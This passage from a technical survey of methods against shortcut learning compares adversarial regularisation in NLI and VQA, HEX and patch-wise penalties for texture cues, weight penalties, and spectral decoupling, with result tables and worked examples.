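A small loss on the full test set is expected, since the cues work there. A model that ignores the cues should gain on SNLI-hard, which contains only the pairs that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, but both methods lost accuracy there too. SNLI-hard makes up about a third of the test set, so the table implies that premise swapping lowered accuracy on the easy pairs from about 92% to about 90%, compared with a loss of 12 points on the hard ones. Belinkov and colleagues suggest that SNLI-hard may still contain cues, but acknowledge that the encoder may instead have lost information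 about the hypothesis.

The adversary also left most of the cue information in place. When Belinkov and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new hypothesis-only classifier on its output, the classifier did almost as well as a hypothesis-only model trained from scratch. Such a classifier reached 63.3% even with an encoder whose weights were random, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The encoders received pretrained word vectors that did not change during training, and these probably carried much of the information. Strong premise swapping reduced leakage below the level of the random encoder, but it also greatly reduced accuracy on the task.

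The adversary did better on other datasets. In *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, models trained on SNLI with a hypothesis-only adversary beat ordinarily trained models on 9 of 12 other test sets, usually by less than two points. Premise swapping improved results on five and worsened them on seven, with much larger changes in both directions. The researchers chose the strength of each method separately for each target dataset, using labelled examples from that dataset, which a designer may not have.

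One of the large gains is suspicious. Premise swapping raised accuracy on the ADD-ONE-RTE dataset by 17.3 points, but the same model lost 49.6 points on SNLI. Its SNLI accuracy fell to about 34.6%, roughly the score for giving every pair the same label. A model whose predictions no longer depended on the sentences could still gain on a new dataset if most of the examples had the label it predicted most often.

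### More adversaries and smaller representations

The size of the representation affects how much bias training against a single adversary can remove. Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding the Hypothesis-Only Bias in Natural Language Inference via Ensemble Adversarial Training*, trained InferSent with up to 20 hypothesis-only adversaries at once. They then froze the encoder and trained 20 new linear classifiers to predict the label from the hypothesis. The table gives the accuracy of the best of these classifiers.

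| Numbers in the representation | No adversary | 1 adversary | 5 adversaries | 20 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 65% | 44% | 42% | 44% |
| 512 | 65% | 52% | 45% | 44% |
| 2,048 | 66% | 62% | 58% | 53% |

Training with a single adversary reduced leakage much more when the representation had 256 numbers than when it had 2,048, the size Belinkov and colleagues had used. This helps explain why their retrained classifier recovered so much information. With one adversary and the largest representation, raising λ reduced leakage only when it also sharply reduced task accuracy. With 20 adversaries, task accuracy did not fall sharply even at the highest values of λ.

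The table covers only linear classifiers. When the largest representation was trained against ten linear adversaries, a linear classifier reached 56% on it, but a nonlinear one reached 66%. A linear classifier also scores 66% when the representation is trained without any adversary. Making the adversaries nonlinear lowered the nonlinear classifier's score only to 62%.

On SNLI-hard, 20 adversaries raised accuracy by 1.6 points, a statistically significant gain. The 1.1-point gain from one adversary was not significant. Over 13 test sets, including SNLI itself, the average gain was 1.6 points with one adversary and 2.5 with several. Stacey and colleagues conclude that models generalise better when their representations contain less cue information. But most of the average gain from several adversaries comes from two test sets, where accuracy rose by 12.2 and 13.5 points. The mean gain on the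 other eleven was 0.6 points.

Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found the opposite relation for methods that push a language model towards unbiased predictions. The harder the method pushed, the more information about the cue they could extract from the model's representations. The two findings are compatible because those methods act on predictions, whereas a hypothesis-only adversary acts on the representation. They are another reason not to judge a model's use of a cue from leakage alone.

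### Question-only adversaries

*Overcoming Language Priors in Visual Question Answering with Adversarial Regularization* (Ramakrishnan, Agrawal and Lee, 2018) had already applied the same idea to questions about pictures. Its adversary was a small network that predicted the answer from the encoded question alone.

A question should narrow the possible answers without determining which one is correct. Suppose half of the questions call for "yes" or "no" and the other half call for a colour. If the adversary can learn nothing about the answer from the encoded question, the encoding cannot indicate which kind of question was asked, since that would rule out half of the answers. If the picture gives no hint of this either, the final classifier can be right at most half of the time, however accurately it processes the picture. Ramakrishnan and colleagues observed this kind of failure when λ was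 large. The encoding no longer indicated even that a question beginning "What color" called for a colour.

They therefore added a term based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers. Training adjusts the question encoder to increase

entropy of the adversary's prediction − entropy of the main model's prediction

The question alone should leave several answers open, and the picture should decide between them. On VQA-CP v2, the second version of the dataset with re-sorted answers, an older model scored 25.0% after ordinary training, 27.2% with the adversary, 25.8% with the entropy term and 33.3% with both. The model also worked over a wider range of λ with the entropy term. A stronger model improved only from 39.7% to 41.2% with both terms. Its accuracy rose from 42.3% to 65.5% on yes/no questions, but fell from about 46% to 35.5% on questions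 whose answer was not yes, no or a number.

Grand and Belinkov (2019), in *Adversarial Regularization for Visual Question Answering*, studied these side effects in a more recent model. They held back a tenth of the training data to measure in-distribution accuracy. "Other" questions in the table are those whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

| Dataset and method | Test, all questions | Test, yes/no | Test, other | In-distribution |
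|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v1, ordinary training | 37.9% | 42.6% | 42.7% | 65.8% |
| VQA-CP v1, adversary | 45.7% | 77.6% | 27.0% | 46.9% |
| VQA-CP v2, ordinary training | 38.8% | 41.7% | 44.6% | 67.8% |
| VQA-CP v2, adversary | 36.3% | 59.3% | 30.4% | 50.6% |
| VQA-CP v2, adversary with schedule | 42.3% | 59.7% | 40.8% | 56.9% |

On the first version of the dataset, the adversary raised test accuracy by almost 8 points but lowered in-distribution accuracy by almost 19. The gain came entirely from yes/no questions, and accuracy on questions beginning "what color is the" fell from 47.7% to 21.4%. In one mistake that Grand and Belinkov examined, the model answered "beach" when asked which animal was in the picture. In another, it focused on a bright orange parrot instead of the part of the picture that the question was about.

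On the second version, no setting of the adversary beat ordinary training until Grand and Belinkov introduced it gradually. They kept the reversed gradient at zero for the first 2,000 training steps, so the question encoder could learn from the main task alone, then increased it linearly over the next 4,000. The gradients became steadier and test accuracy rose by 6 points. The schedule did not help on the first version, where the cues are stronger and the ordinary model began to overfit about twice as quickly. The model had probably already come to depend on the cues by the time the adversary took effect.

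Grand and Belinkov chose the adversary's strength by the model's score on the test set, as Ramakrishnan and colleagues had done. VQA-CP has no validation set with a shifted answer distribution, and data held back from training would favour the weakest adversary, because any adversary lowers in-distribution accuracy. They reported results for many settings to make this choice visible. Even so, the test scores show how well the method can perform when it is tuned on the shifted distribution.

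### Gains from reversed answers

That knowledge helps a great deal on VQA-CP, because answers that are common in training are rare in testing, and vice versa. In the first version, about 90% of training questions beginning "Is there a" have the answer "no". If the proportions are exactly reversed in testing, always answering "no" scores 10% and always answering "yes" scores 90%. Grand and Belinkov's ordinary model scored 16.8% on these questions and their adversarial model scored 93.4%. Always answering "yes" would have done nearly as well as the adversarial model, though they took its high scores on yes/no questions as a sign that it had, to some degree, learned to answer them without relying on the wording.

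Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, measured how well such guessing can perform. One of their methods ignores the picture and draws an answer at random, weighting each answer by the inverse of its training frequency for that type of question. Another trains a model in the ordinary way and then excludes its highest-scoring answer. They also tested a penalty, similar to premise swapping, that pairs each question with a random picture and lowers the probability of the right answer. The table compares these methods on VQA-CP v2.

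| Method | Test, all questions | Test, yes/no | Test, other | In-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 38.8% | 43.0% | 44.0% | 64.7% |
| Random guesses, inverted frequencies | 31.8% | 83.3% | 0.0% | 24.4% |
| Favourite answer forbidden | 40.6% | 82.4% | 22.3% | 30.9% |
| Random-picture penalty, weight 5 | 51.2% | 75.1% | 46.0% | 59.3% |
| Random-picture penalty, weight 12 | 55.4% | 83.9% | 44.2% | 54.2% |

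Inverted guessing beat every published method in the comparison on yes/no questions and on questions about numbers. The model with the strongest penalty had the best overall test score, but its in-distribution accuracy fell by more than 10 points. Most researchers had missed such losses because they measured in-distribution accuracy after retraining the model on the original dataset, VQA v2, where "yes" and "no" are about equally common. A method that inverts the answers does little harm on such data because there is little imbalance to invert. After retraining on VQA v2, the model with the strongest penalty scored 57.2%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary training.

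Adversarial training can unintentionally produce the same inversion, because gradient reversal rewards the encoder more for making the adversary confidently wrong than for making it unsure. Tuning the adversary's strength on the test set then favours the settings that invert the answers most.

Teney and colleagues recommend testing the same trained model both in and out of distribution, and focusing on the "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work. By that standard, the random-picture penalty with a weight of 5 gave a real but small improvement, gaining 2 points on "other" questions in the test and losing about 2 in distribution. Grand and Belinkov's adversary reduced accuracy on these questions in both versions of the dataset. In Ramakrishnan and colleagues' results on VQA-CP v2, adding both terms helped the older model with "other" questions but hurt the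 stronger one.

Simply fitting the training data less closely can also raise scores on VQA-CP. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, examined two methods that train a model to attend to the right part of a picture. One uses records of where people looked, and the other uses written explanations. Training with the records raised test accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2%, but training with random regions raised it to 48.1%. They then replaced the regions with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. Applying this penalty to a fixed 1% of the training data raised test accuracy to 48.9% and lowered training accuracy from 84.0% to 78.0%.

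Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods work by reducing the model's bias towards common answers. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, reply that such tests are unfair to methods that direct attention, because the model's representation of the picture often lacks the relevant object. They found much larger benefits after correcting for this. Their reply does not apply to the question-only adversary, which does not guide the model's attention to any part of the picture.

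### Texture as the part to ignore

In a photograph, the cue and the intended signal often occupy the same pixels, so they are harder to separate than a premise and a hypothesis. Wang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Representations by Projecting Superficial Statistics Out*, instead built a second network branch that can detect texture but little else, and trained the main network to avoid what this branch detects.

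The branch imitates the *grey-level co-occurrence matrix*, an older tool for describing texture. The matrix counts how often a pixel of one brightness lies next to a pixel of another. For example, the rows 0 1 0 1 and 0 0 1 1 contain the same values in a different order. The first has two steps from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, while the second has only one step from 0 to 1 and none from 1 to 0. Fine stripes and broad bands therefore produce different matrices. Moving a large object across the picture changes the counts very little, so they carry little information about shape.

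Ordinary counting has no useful gradient, so Wang and colleagues replaced it with a smooth approximation:

G = s(a; φ_a)·s(d; φ_d)ᵀ, where s(u; φ) = min(max(u − φ, 0), 1)

Here a lists the brightness of every pixel, and d lists the difference between each pixel and its neighbour. The function s is 0 below the threshold φ, rises steadily above it, and levels off at 1. Each entry of G approximately counts the pixels whose brightness exceeds one threshold and whose difference from the neighbour exceeds another. With 16 thresholds for each, G has 256 entries, and gradient descent can adjust the thresholds.

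To check what the branch detects, it was trained to recognise digits from four datasets, and its features were tested on two tasks. They identified which dataset an image came from 73.8% of the time (chance is 25%), but identified the digit only 16.1% of the time (chance is 10%). Features from an ordinary network layer scored 68.6% and 44.7%. The branch is therefore much more specific to texture than an ordinary layer, though its features still carry some information about the digit.

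Wang and colleagues used gradient reversal in two ways. In one, a small network predicts the texture features from the encoder's representation, and the encoder is trained to make those predictions inaccurate. The other trains the main network's outputs to be independent of the texture branch's outputs. These adversaries predict a description of the texture rather than the task label, but they too need no labels for the cue.

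### The HEX projection

Their main method, HEX, replaces the contest with a calculation. The final layer receives both the encoder's representation and the texture features. For a batch of images, let F_A be its outputs when it has both, and F_G its outputs when zeros replace the encoder's representation. Each matrix has a row for every image and a column for every class. HEX computes

F_L = (I − F_G(F_GᵀF_G)⁻¹F_Gᵀ)·F_A

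where I is the identity matrix. This is the part of F_A that a linear regression on F_G cannot explain. Training applies the loss to F_L. At test time, the texture branch is unnecessary, and zeros replace its features. The inverse exists only if the batch contains at least as many images as there are classes.

A batch of four images with a single output column shows the effect. Let the labels be +1, +1, −1 and −1, and let the signal s equal them. The texture output g is +1, +1, −1 and +1, so its sign is wrong for the last image. The combined output s + g is 2, 2, −2 and 0, which leaves the last image unclassified. Regressing these values on g gives a coefficient of 1.5. Subtracting 1.5g leaves 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, which all have the correct sign.

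The result equals s − 0.5g. HEX has removed both the texture's contribution and the part of the signal that texture predicts, much as LEACE does to a representation. The three images on which texture agrees with the label now have small margins, so they keep contributing to the gradient, which should counteract gradient starvation.

HEX worked best when Wang and colleagues planted a strong cue. They pasted cartoon faces onto backgrounds that matched the facial expression in training but not in testing. As the match strengthened, most methods lost accuracy, while HEX and one of the gradient-reversal versions stayed fairly stable. On PACS, where the classifier has to recognise objects in an unfamiliar style, HEX raised the average accuracy of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, from 67.0% to 70.2%, compared with 69.5% for gradient reversal.

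The results were worse on Office, a dataset of 31 kinds of object from three sources: Amazon product pictures, webcam images and DSLR photographs. The classifier was trained on two sources and tested on the third.

| Test source | Ordinary training | HEX |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 11.2% | 14.7% |
| Webcam | 40.0% | 37.8% |
| DSLR camera | 40.5% | 34.3% |

Wang and colleagues argue that the two tests in which their method did worse support it. The webcam and DSLR images have similar backgrounds, so a classifier that uses the background does well when it trains on one set and is tested on the other. Only the Amazon test changes the background. This explanation is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the results and did not test it by removing the backgrounds. The results do show that suppressing a cue can hurt performance when the cue still works in the new setting.

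### Penalising the predictive power of patches

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, returned to an adversary that predicts the task label. In their method, patch-wise adversarial regularisation (PAR), the adversary sees one small patch at a time. An early convolutional layer produces a vector gⱼ for each of n positions in the image, and each vector depends only on the pixels near that position. The adversary h predicts the label y from every vector separately, using the same weights at each position. The rest of the network minimises

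L_y − (λ/n)·Σⱼ ℓ(h(gⱼ), y)

The early layer therefore has to produce vectors that individually carry little information about the class but together determine it. A single patch shows colour and fine texture but not the outline of an object. Wang and colleagues first train the network normally, then add the penalty.

In the CIFAR-10 test of PAR, models were trained on ordinary photographs and tested on images altered in four ways. The comparison included a domain-adversarial network, which also trained on unlabelled test images, and information dropout, which adds noise to the representation.

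| Alteration | Ordinary training | Domain-adversarial network | Information dropout | HEX | PAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour removed | 87.7% | 87.3% | 86.4% | 87.6% | 88.1% |
| Colours inverted | 62.8% | 64.3% | 57.6% | 62.4% | 66.2% |
| Random frequencies deleted | 43.0% | 33.4% | 41.3% | 42.5% | 47.0% |
| High frequencies deleted | 62.4% | 63.3% | 60.3% | 61.9% | 63.8% |
| Average | 63.9% | 62.0% | 61.4% | 63.6% | 66.3% |

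PAR was the only method in the table to beat ordinary training on average, by 2.4 points. Accuracy on unaltered images, about 92% after ordinary training, changed little. The gain may be modest because individual patches were only weakly predictive to begin with. The patch classifier was right about 20% of the time before the penalty and about 15% afterwards, where guessing would give 10%. Many weakly predictive patches can still form a reliable cue together, and PAR does not penalise the combination.

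On PACS, PAR raised AlexNet's average accuracy from 67.0% to 71.3%, slightly more than HEX did. Most of the gain came from sketches, where accuracy rose from 54.0% to 62.6%, while on photographs it rose by less than a point. Sketches are the only one of the four styles without colour, so a penalty on local colour should help most there. Applying the penalty to the network's second layer, whose patches are larger, raised accuracy on sketches to 64.1%.

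To test this on a larger scale, Wang and colleagues built ImageNet-Sketch, which has 50 black-and-white images for each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They searched the web for "sketch of" followed by the name of the class, deleted irrelevant results by hand, and added flipped or rotated copies where too few images remained. AlexNet, trained on ImageNet's photographs, classified 12.0% of the sketches correctly. Five more passes through the photographs with PAR raised this to 13.1%, and HEX reached 12.9%. A domain-adversarial network that also trained on unlabelled sketches reached 13.6%.

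PAR's small net gain came from correcting 1,617 of AlexNet's mistakes while introducing 1,098 new ones. AlexNet had mistaken stethoscopes for hooks and Afghan hounds for mops, apparently because of the stethoscopes' curve and the texture of the hounds' fur. PAR classified these correctly, but it mistook some keyboards with missing keys for crossword puzzles, which have a similar overall layout.

### When texture defines the class

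HEX and PAR both treat local patterns as cues rather than as the intended signal. If texture were the intended signal, as when a classifier has to tell one kind of cloth from another, g would equal s on every image in the worked example for HEX. The projection would leave zero, and the network would have nothing to learn from. In practice, training might avoid this by making the texture branch useless. Wang and colleagues warn that the branch can learn meaningless outputs, in which case the projection removes nothing of value and HEX becomes ordinary training.

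PAR would do less damage, because the main loss still rewards accuracy and λ limits the penalty. The adversary also would not detect a pattern too large for one patch. But PAR penalises the network when a single patch can identify the class, and Wang and colleagues accept that this can lower in-distribution accuracy when local patterns truly predict the label. They saw a similar problem with HEX on plain MNIST digits, where accuracy dropped slightly because the texture branch had also learned something about the digits.

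The benchmarks for both methods consist of digits, faces and everyday objects, which people recognise largely by shape. Satellite and aerial images would be a harder test, because Burgert and colleagues found that classifiers of such images depend more on texture.

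## Penalties on weights and outputs

A penalty on the weights is simpler than an adversary because it only adds a term to the loss. The term grows with the size of the weights, in the hope that the classifier will stop using the cue before it stops using the intended signal. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025) tested this idea in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* and found that penalties sometimes suppress the signal along with the cue.

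One analysis uses a linear layer whose inputs are already meaningful features. Some of these are known concepts, the parts of the intended signal that an expert has listed. Others are unknown concepts, which belong to the signal but are missing from the list. The rest are cues. In a waterbird classifier, the expert might list the shape of the beak but forget the webbed feet, and the cue would be the water behind the bird. The layer multiplies each feature j by a weight θⱼ and adds the results, so a feature whose weight is zero has no effect on the output.

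### Four penalties

Each penalty is a function of the weights, and training adds λ times its value to the loss:

- L1: Σⱼ |θⱼ|
- L2, also called ridge or weight decay: Σⱼ θⱼ²
- EYE (expert yielded estimates): ‖θ_X‖₁ + √(‖θ_X‖₁² + ‖θ_K‖₂²)
- Causal effect: Σⱼ (θⱼ − τⱼ)²

L1 tends to set some weights to exactly zero, whereas L2 shrinks large weights most and rarely removes any.

In the EYE formula, θ_K contains the weights on the expert's known concepts and θ_X contains all the others. ‖θ_X‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights in θ_X, and ‖θ_K‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights in θ_K. A weight of 1 on one known concept gives a penalty of 1, but the same weight on one other feature gives a penalty of 2. The penalty therefore encourages the classifier to use known concepts where it can.

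A causal-effect penalty pulls each feature's influence on the prediction towards an estimate of its influence on the label. In a linear layer, a feature's influence is its weight, so the penalty can take the form above, where τⱼ is the estimate for feature j. Changing a cue does not change the label, so its τⱼ should be zero. Hong and colleagues specified which feature was the cue when they applied this penalty, so their results show how it performs when the cue is correctly identified.

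### L2 can increase the weight on a cue

One of the propositions in the paper by Hong and colleagues states that L2 never enlarges a cue's weight. A case with two features contradicts it. Let the signal s and the cue c both have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, and let the label equal s. The true weights are 1 on the signal and 0 on the cue, and least-squares regression without a penalty finds them. With an L2 penalty of strength λ, the weights solve

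(Σ + λI)·θ = Σ·θ*

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, I is the identity matrix and θ* = (1, 0) contains the true weights. For λ = 0.1, the solution is 0.725 on the signal and 0.225 on the cue.

The cue gains weight because L2 penalises the square of each weight, so two moderate weights incur a smaller penalty than one large weight. The signal and the cue are nearly interchangeable in the training data, so splitting the weight between them barely affects the training loss.

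| λ | Weight on signal | Weight on cue | Cue ÷ signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.725 | 0.225 | 0.31 |
| 0.44 | 0.500 | 0.313 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.373 | 0.282 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.88 |

The cue's weight is largest when λ is about 0.44. Above that, both weights fall, but the ratio of the cue's weight to the signal's keeps rising towards 0.9. A classifier uses only the sign of the output, so this ratio matters more than the size of the weights. With λ = 0.1, the mean squared error is 0.015 on data like the training set and 0.238 when the correlation between signal and cue reverses. Without the penalty, both errors are zero.

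The published proof fails because it changes coordinates and never changes back. It describes the features by uncorrelated combinations, here the sum and the difference of s and c. L2 does shrink the weight on each combination. For λ = 0.1, it multiplies the weight on the sum by 0.95 and the weight on the difference by 0.5. But the cue's true weight is zero only because the contributions from the sum and the difference cancel exactly, so shrinking them by different amounts leaves the cue with a nonzero weight. The proof therefore bounds the weights on the combinations and the overall length of the weight vector, but not the weight on any one feature. The proposition does hold when the features are uncorrelated, but then the cue cannot substitute for the signal.

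An experiment by Hong and colleagues also conflicts with the proposition. L2 gave a higher test error than no penalty once the correlation between the cue and the unknown concepts reached about 0.15. L2 could have caused some of the extra error by shrinking the weights on the concepts, but the two-feature case shows that it can also increase reliance on the cue.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, proved a more general version of this result. They measure reliance on a cue by pairing the cue from one input with an unrelated signal, such as the blue background of a boat with a truck. Reliance is the covariance between the model's output on the new input and the original label, which is "boat" in this example. In the two-feature case with λ = 0.1, reliance is 0.9 × 0.225, or about 0.20. They show that, in linear regression with more examples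 than features, reliance is zero on average without a penalty, rises as the penalty strengthens, and eventually falls because every output shrinks towards zero.

They also prove that, with enough data, the penalty strength with the lowest in-distribution test loss lies in the range where reliance on the cue still rises with the penalty. Some penalty helps because it reduces the effect of label noise, and the cue is a useful substitute for the signal as long as the two remain correlated. A designer who tunes L2 on held-out training data will therefore tend to choose a strength that makes the model depend on the cue.

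Bombari and Mondelli found that a two-layer neural network relied on the cue even with almost no penalty. They explain this with a simplified network whose first layer is random and fixed. When such a network is very wide, its predictions match those of a linear regression with an L2 penalty, even if no penalty was added. The strength of this implicit penalty depends on the network's activation function. With tanh, a common choice, it was about 0.05, and the network relied on the cue. With an almost linear function, it was about 0.005, and reliance was close to zero.

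L2 works less well when the cue has a larger amplitude. If the cue in the two-feature case is three times as large, its contribution to the output at λ = 0.1 rises from 0.225 to 0.298, because the classifier can get the same effect from a smaller weight. Puli and colleagues saw this in a version of their linear experiment with 800 inputs, where the cue had ten times the signal's amplitude. A very weak L2 penalty, with a coefficient of 10⁻⁸, raised accuracy on the reversed test set to about 50%, but larger coefficients made accuracy worse than with no penalty.

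### Where the cue gets its predictive power

Hong and colleagues compared the penalties on three kinds of synthetic data, in which the cue was tied to the known concepts, the unknown concepts or the label. To see why this matters, suppose the label is the sum of one known and one unknown concept, each with variance 1, and the cue has three times their amplitude. In the first two cases, the cue has a correlation of 0.9 with the concept it is tied to and adds no information of its own. In the third, it is unrelated to both concepts but predicts a part of the label that they do not. The table gives the cue's contribution to the output when λ = 0.1.

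| Cue tied to | No penalty | L2 | L1 | EYE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known concept | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Unknown concept | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Label | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

L1 and L2 treat known and unknown concepts alike, so their first two rows are the same. When the cue stands in for a known concept, EYE nearly excludes the cue because it penalises the listed feature less. When the cue stands in for an unknown concept, both are unlisted and EYE penalises them by the same rule. The cue then incurs the smaller penalty, because its larger amplitude means it needs a smaller weight for the same effect. EYE does worse than L1 in this case at the same λ because it penalises unlisted features more heavily.

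Putting all the features on the same scale removes this advantage. L1 and EYE then keep the cue's weight at zero in the first two cases, while L2 still gives it a weight of 0.225. Rescaling is not always enough for L1. If the cue has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two known concepts, it can replace a little of the weight on both while adding only one weight to the penalty. At λ = 0.1, L1 gives the cue a weight of 0.04 and L2 gives it 0.24, but EYE still gives it zero.

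None of these three penalties helps much when the cue correlates with the label. The cue reduces the training loss in a way that no concept can, so the classifier uses it despite the penalty. Strengthening the penalty makes the problem worse. In the third case, L1 eliminates both concepts at λ = 2 but eliminates the cue only at λ = 3.

A causal-effect penalty that targets only the cue works in all three cases. Strengthening it pushes the cue's weight to zero, while both concepts keep their weights of 1. But a designer who knows which input to a linear layer is the cue could get the same result by deleting that input. The penalty is useful mainly when the causal effects are uncertain estimates, a harder situation than the one Hong and colleagues tested.

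### Choosing the strength, and moving to a network

Hong and colleagues also applied the penalties to ColorMNIST, MultiNLI and MIMIC, a dataset of hospital patients. They found that workable strengths lay between 0.0001 and 0.1. The classifier still uses the cue if the penalty is too weak, but too strong a penalty removes concepts along with the cue. In-distribution accuracy is a poor guide to the right strength, for the reason Bombari and Mondelli give, so a designer needs some data in which the cue does not predict the label.

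The penalties failed when Hong and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a neural network. One likely reason is that rescaling the weights can shrink a penalty on the first layer without changing the network's output. If the hidden units are ReLUs, halving all the weights into each unit and doubling the weights out of it halves an L1 or EYE penalty, and repeating this makes the penalty negligible. Penalising every layer prevents this, but a hidden unit may combine the cue with several concepts, so that no single weight belongs to the cue alone. Weights on raw pixels are even harder to interpret, because the same pixel may show a bird in one photograph and water in another.

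### Spectral decoupling

A penalty on the outputs avoids the question of which weight belongs to which feature. One such penalty is *spectral decoupling*, the remedy that *Gradient Starvation* proposed for the effect in its title. For a classifier with two classes, training minimises

Σᵢ log(1 + e^(−yᵢfᵢ)) + (λ/2)·Σᵢ fᵢ²

The first sum is the cross-entropy loss from earlier, with label yᵢ and output fᵢ for example i. Pezeshki and colleagues explain the penalty by pointing out that a network can reduce its loss on an example either by becoming more confident about a feature it has already learned or by learning a new one. Becoming more confident also enlarges the outputs for all the other examples with the old feature, and the penalty discourages large outputs.

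According to the mathematical argument for penalising outputs, an L2 penalty on the weights couples the features, which lets one feature suppress the learning of another. When the outputs are penalised instead, the penalty on each direction is proportional to the square of its strength, which cancels the coupling.

With a penalty of 0.1 on the squared output instead of the squared weights, the two-feature regression gives a weight of 0.909 to the signal and 0 to the cue. This penalty shrinks both true weights by the same factor, so a weight of zero stays at zero whatever the correlation or the cue's amplitude.

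With cross-entropy loss, the penalty also gives every example the same ideal margin. For λ = 0.1, an example's penalised loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.63 and rises with any further confidence. Suppose the signal is always right and the cue is right in 90% of examples. If the signal contributes S to the margin and the cue contributes C, the margin is S + C on agreeing examples and S − C on conflicting ones, so both can equal 1.63 only if C is zero.

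Puli and colleagues use this property to explain why spectral decoupling works. They prove that a linear classifier with the same margin on every training example relies only on the signal, if the signal always determines the label and there are fewer features than examples. In their original linear experiment, spectral decoupling raised accuracy on the reversed test set from less than 40% to 100%. They point out that these data violate Pezeshki and colleagues' theoretical assumption that different examples have almost nothing in common. Equal margins are therefore the better explanation, at least for this experiment.

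### The reported gains

Pezeshki and colleagues tested the penalty on the ColorMNIST images from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, after merging the two training sets. Accuracy on the reversed test set rose from 23.7% to 68.4%, close to the 73.0% of a network that saw only grey images. The network had still learned to use colour. When tested on the colours without the digits, it scored 9.4%, the same as the ordinary network. But it was much less confident in these answers, so the digit could outweigh the colour when both were present.

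The penalty alone cannot explain this gain. Consider an image whose more likely label has probability p, given its shape and colour. If the network gives that label an output of f, its expected loss is

p·log(1 + e^(−f)) + (1 − p)·log(1 + e^f) + (λ/2)·f²

The slope of this expression at f = 0 is ½ − p, which is negative, so the best output is positive for every λ. With unlimited data and a flexible network, the penalty would reduce confidence without changing any answer. On ColorMNIST, where a quarter of the labels do not match the digit, such a network would classify by colour and get 85% of the merged training images right. The network trained with spectral decoupling got only 70.0% right, so it was far from this optimum.

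The gain must therefore depend on the course of training. The researchers switched the penalty on after 450 steps, a number they chose using the test set, as they did for every method in the comparison. They caution that this is not realistic and present the result only as a sign that the penalty can influence which features a network learns. They also observed that ordinary overfitting began at about the same step, which might let a designer decide when to switch on the penalty without using the test set.

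The CelebA experiment used (f − γ)² in place of f², with λ and γ chosen separately for each hair colour. Worst-group accuracy rose from 40.4% to 83.2%, while average accuracy fell from 94.6% to 91.6%. A method that uses gender labels reached 87.8% in the worst group. The four values were those that gave the best worst-group accuracy, so choosing them required knowledge of the groups, even though the penalty itself does not use it. Separate values can also compensate for the shortage of blond people in the training data, so some of the improvement may come from predicting "blond" more readily rather than from relying less on gender.

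Tuning is also a concern in later work. *Spectral decoupling allows training transferable neural networks in medical imaging* (2021) used both forms of the penalty and, in one experiment, tuned the four-setting form on the test images.

### Later comparisons

Puli and colleagues compared spectral decoupling with two methods that train a second model. Just Train Twice trains the second model with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. Correct-n-Contrast uses the first model to infer the cue, then trains the second to give examples with the same label similar representations, even when their cues differ. Each cell of the table gives two figures for worst-group accuracy. The first comes from tuning on worst-group accuracy, which requires labels for the cue, and the second from tuning on average accuracy across the classes, which does not.

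| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.8% / 57.5% | 70.8% / 69.1% | 60.1% / 60.7% |
| Spectral decoupling | 81.4% / 70.3% | 80.5% / 78.7% | 69.9% / 67.8% |
| Just Train Twice | 75.2% / 53.3% | 71.7% / 71.7% | 69.9% / 53.4% |
| Correct-n-Contrast | 81.1% / 67.8% | 68.0% / 60.0% | 68.8% / 61.4% |

Spectral decoupling beat ordinary training on all three datasets, with or without labels for the cue. It also took no longer than ordinary training, while Just Train Twice took four times as long on CelebA. Three other losses that encourage equal margins also beat ordinary training throughout, which supports Puli and colleagues' explanation. Each result is an average of only two runs, and ordinary training tuned with labels has a standard deviation of 9.4 points on CelebA.

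The gain on CelebA is about 9 points here, compared with 43 in the original experiment. Most of the difference comes from the baseline, which scored 40.4% in the first study and 72.8% in the second. Puli and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay for every method, and found that these two settings alone could change the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training by more than 20 points. They suggest that high values of both keep the margins from growing, much as spectral decoupling does. *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning* reports a related benefit from large learning rates and small batches. Much of a penalty's apparent success against shortcuts may therefore come from comparing it with a poorly tuned baseline.

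### What a penalty must know

An L2 penalty on the weights uses no information about which features are cues. It favours the features that reduce the loss most for a given size of weight, and these often include cues with a large amplitude. An L1 penalty has a similar effect, but it is less likely to split weight between a signal and a cue that substitutes for it. Both penalties can help when the cue is weaker and harder to extract than the signal, but such a cue is unlikely to become a shortcut even without them.

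EYE and the causal-effect penalty need information about particular features, and they are most useful when that information is incomplete. A designer with a full list of the concepts could delete every other input, and one with a full list of the cues could delete the cues. EYE is suited to a partial list of concepts, provided that the cue mainly duplicates concepts on the list. For photographs and text, the designer would first need an encoder that separates the concepts from the cue.

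Spectral decoupling does not need a list, but the case for it is strongest when the signal determines the label in every example. This is roughly true of Waterbirds, but not of ColorMNIST or of any diagnosis that cannot be made from a scan alone. In those tasks a cue can carry information that the signal lacks, and penalising confidence does not push the network to rely on the signal instead of the cue.

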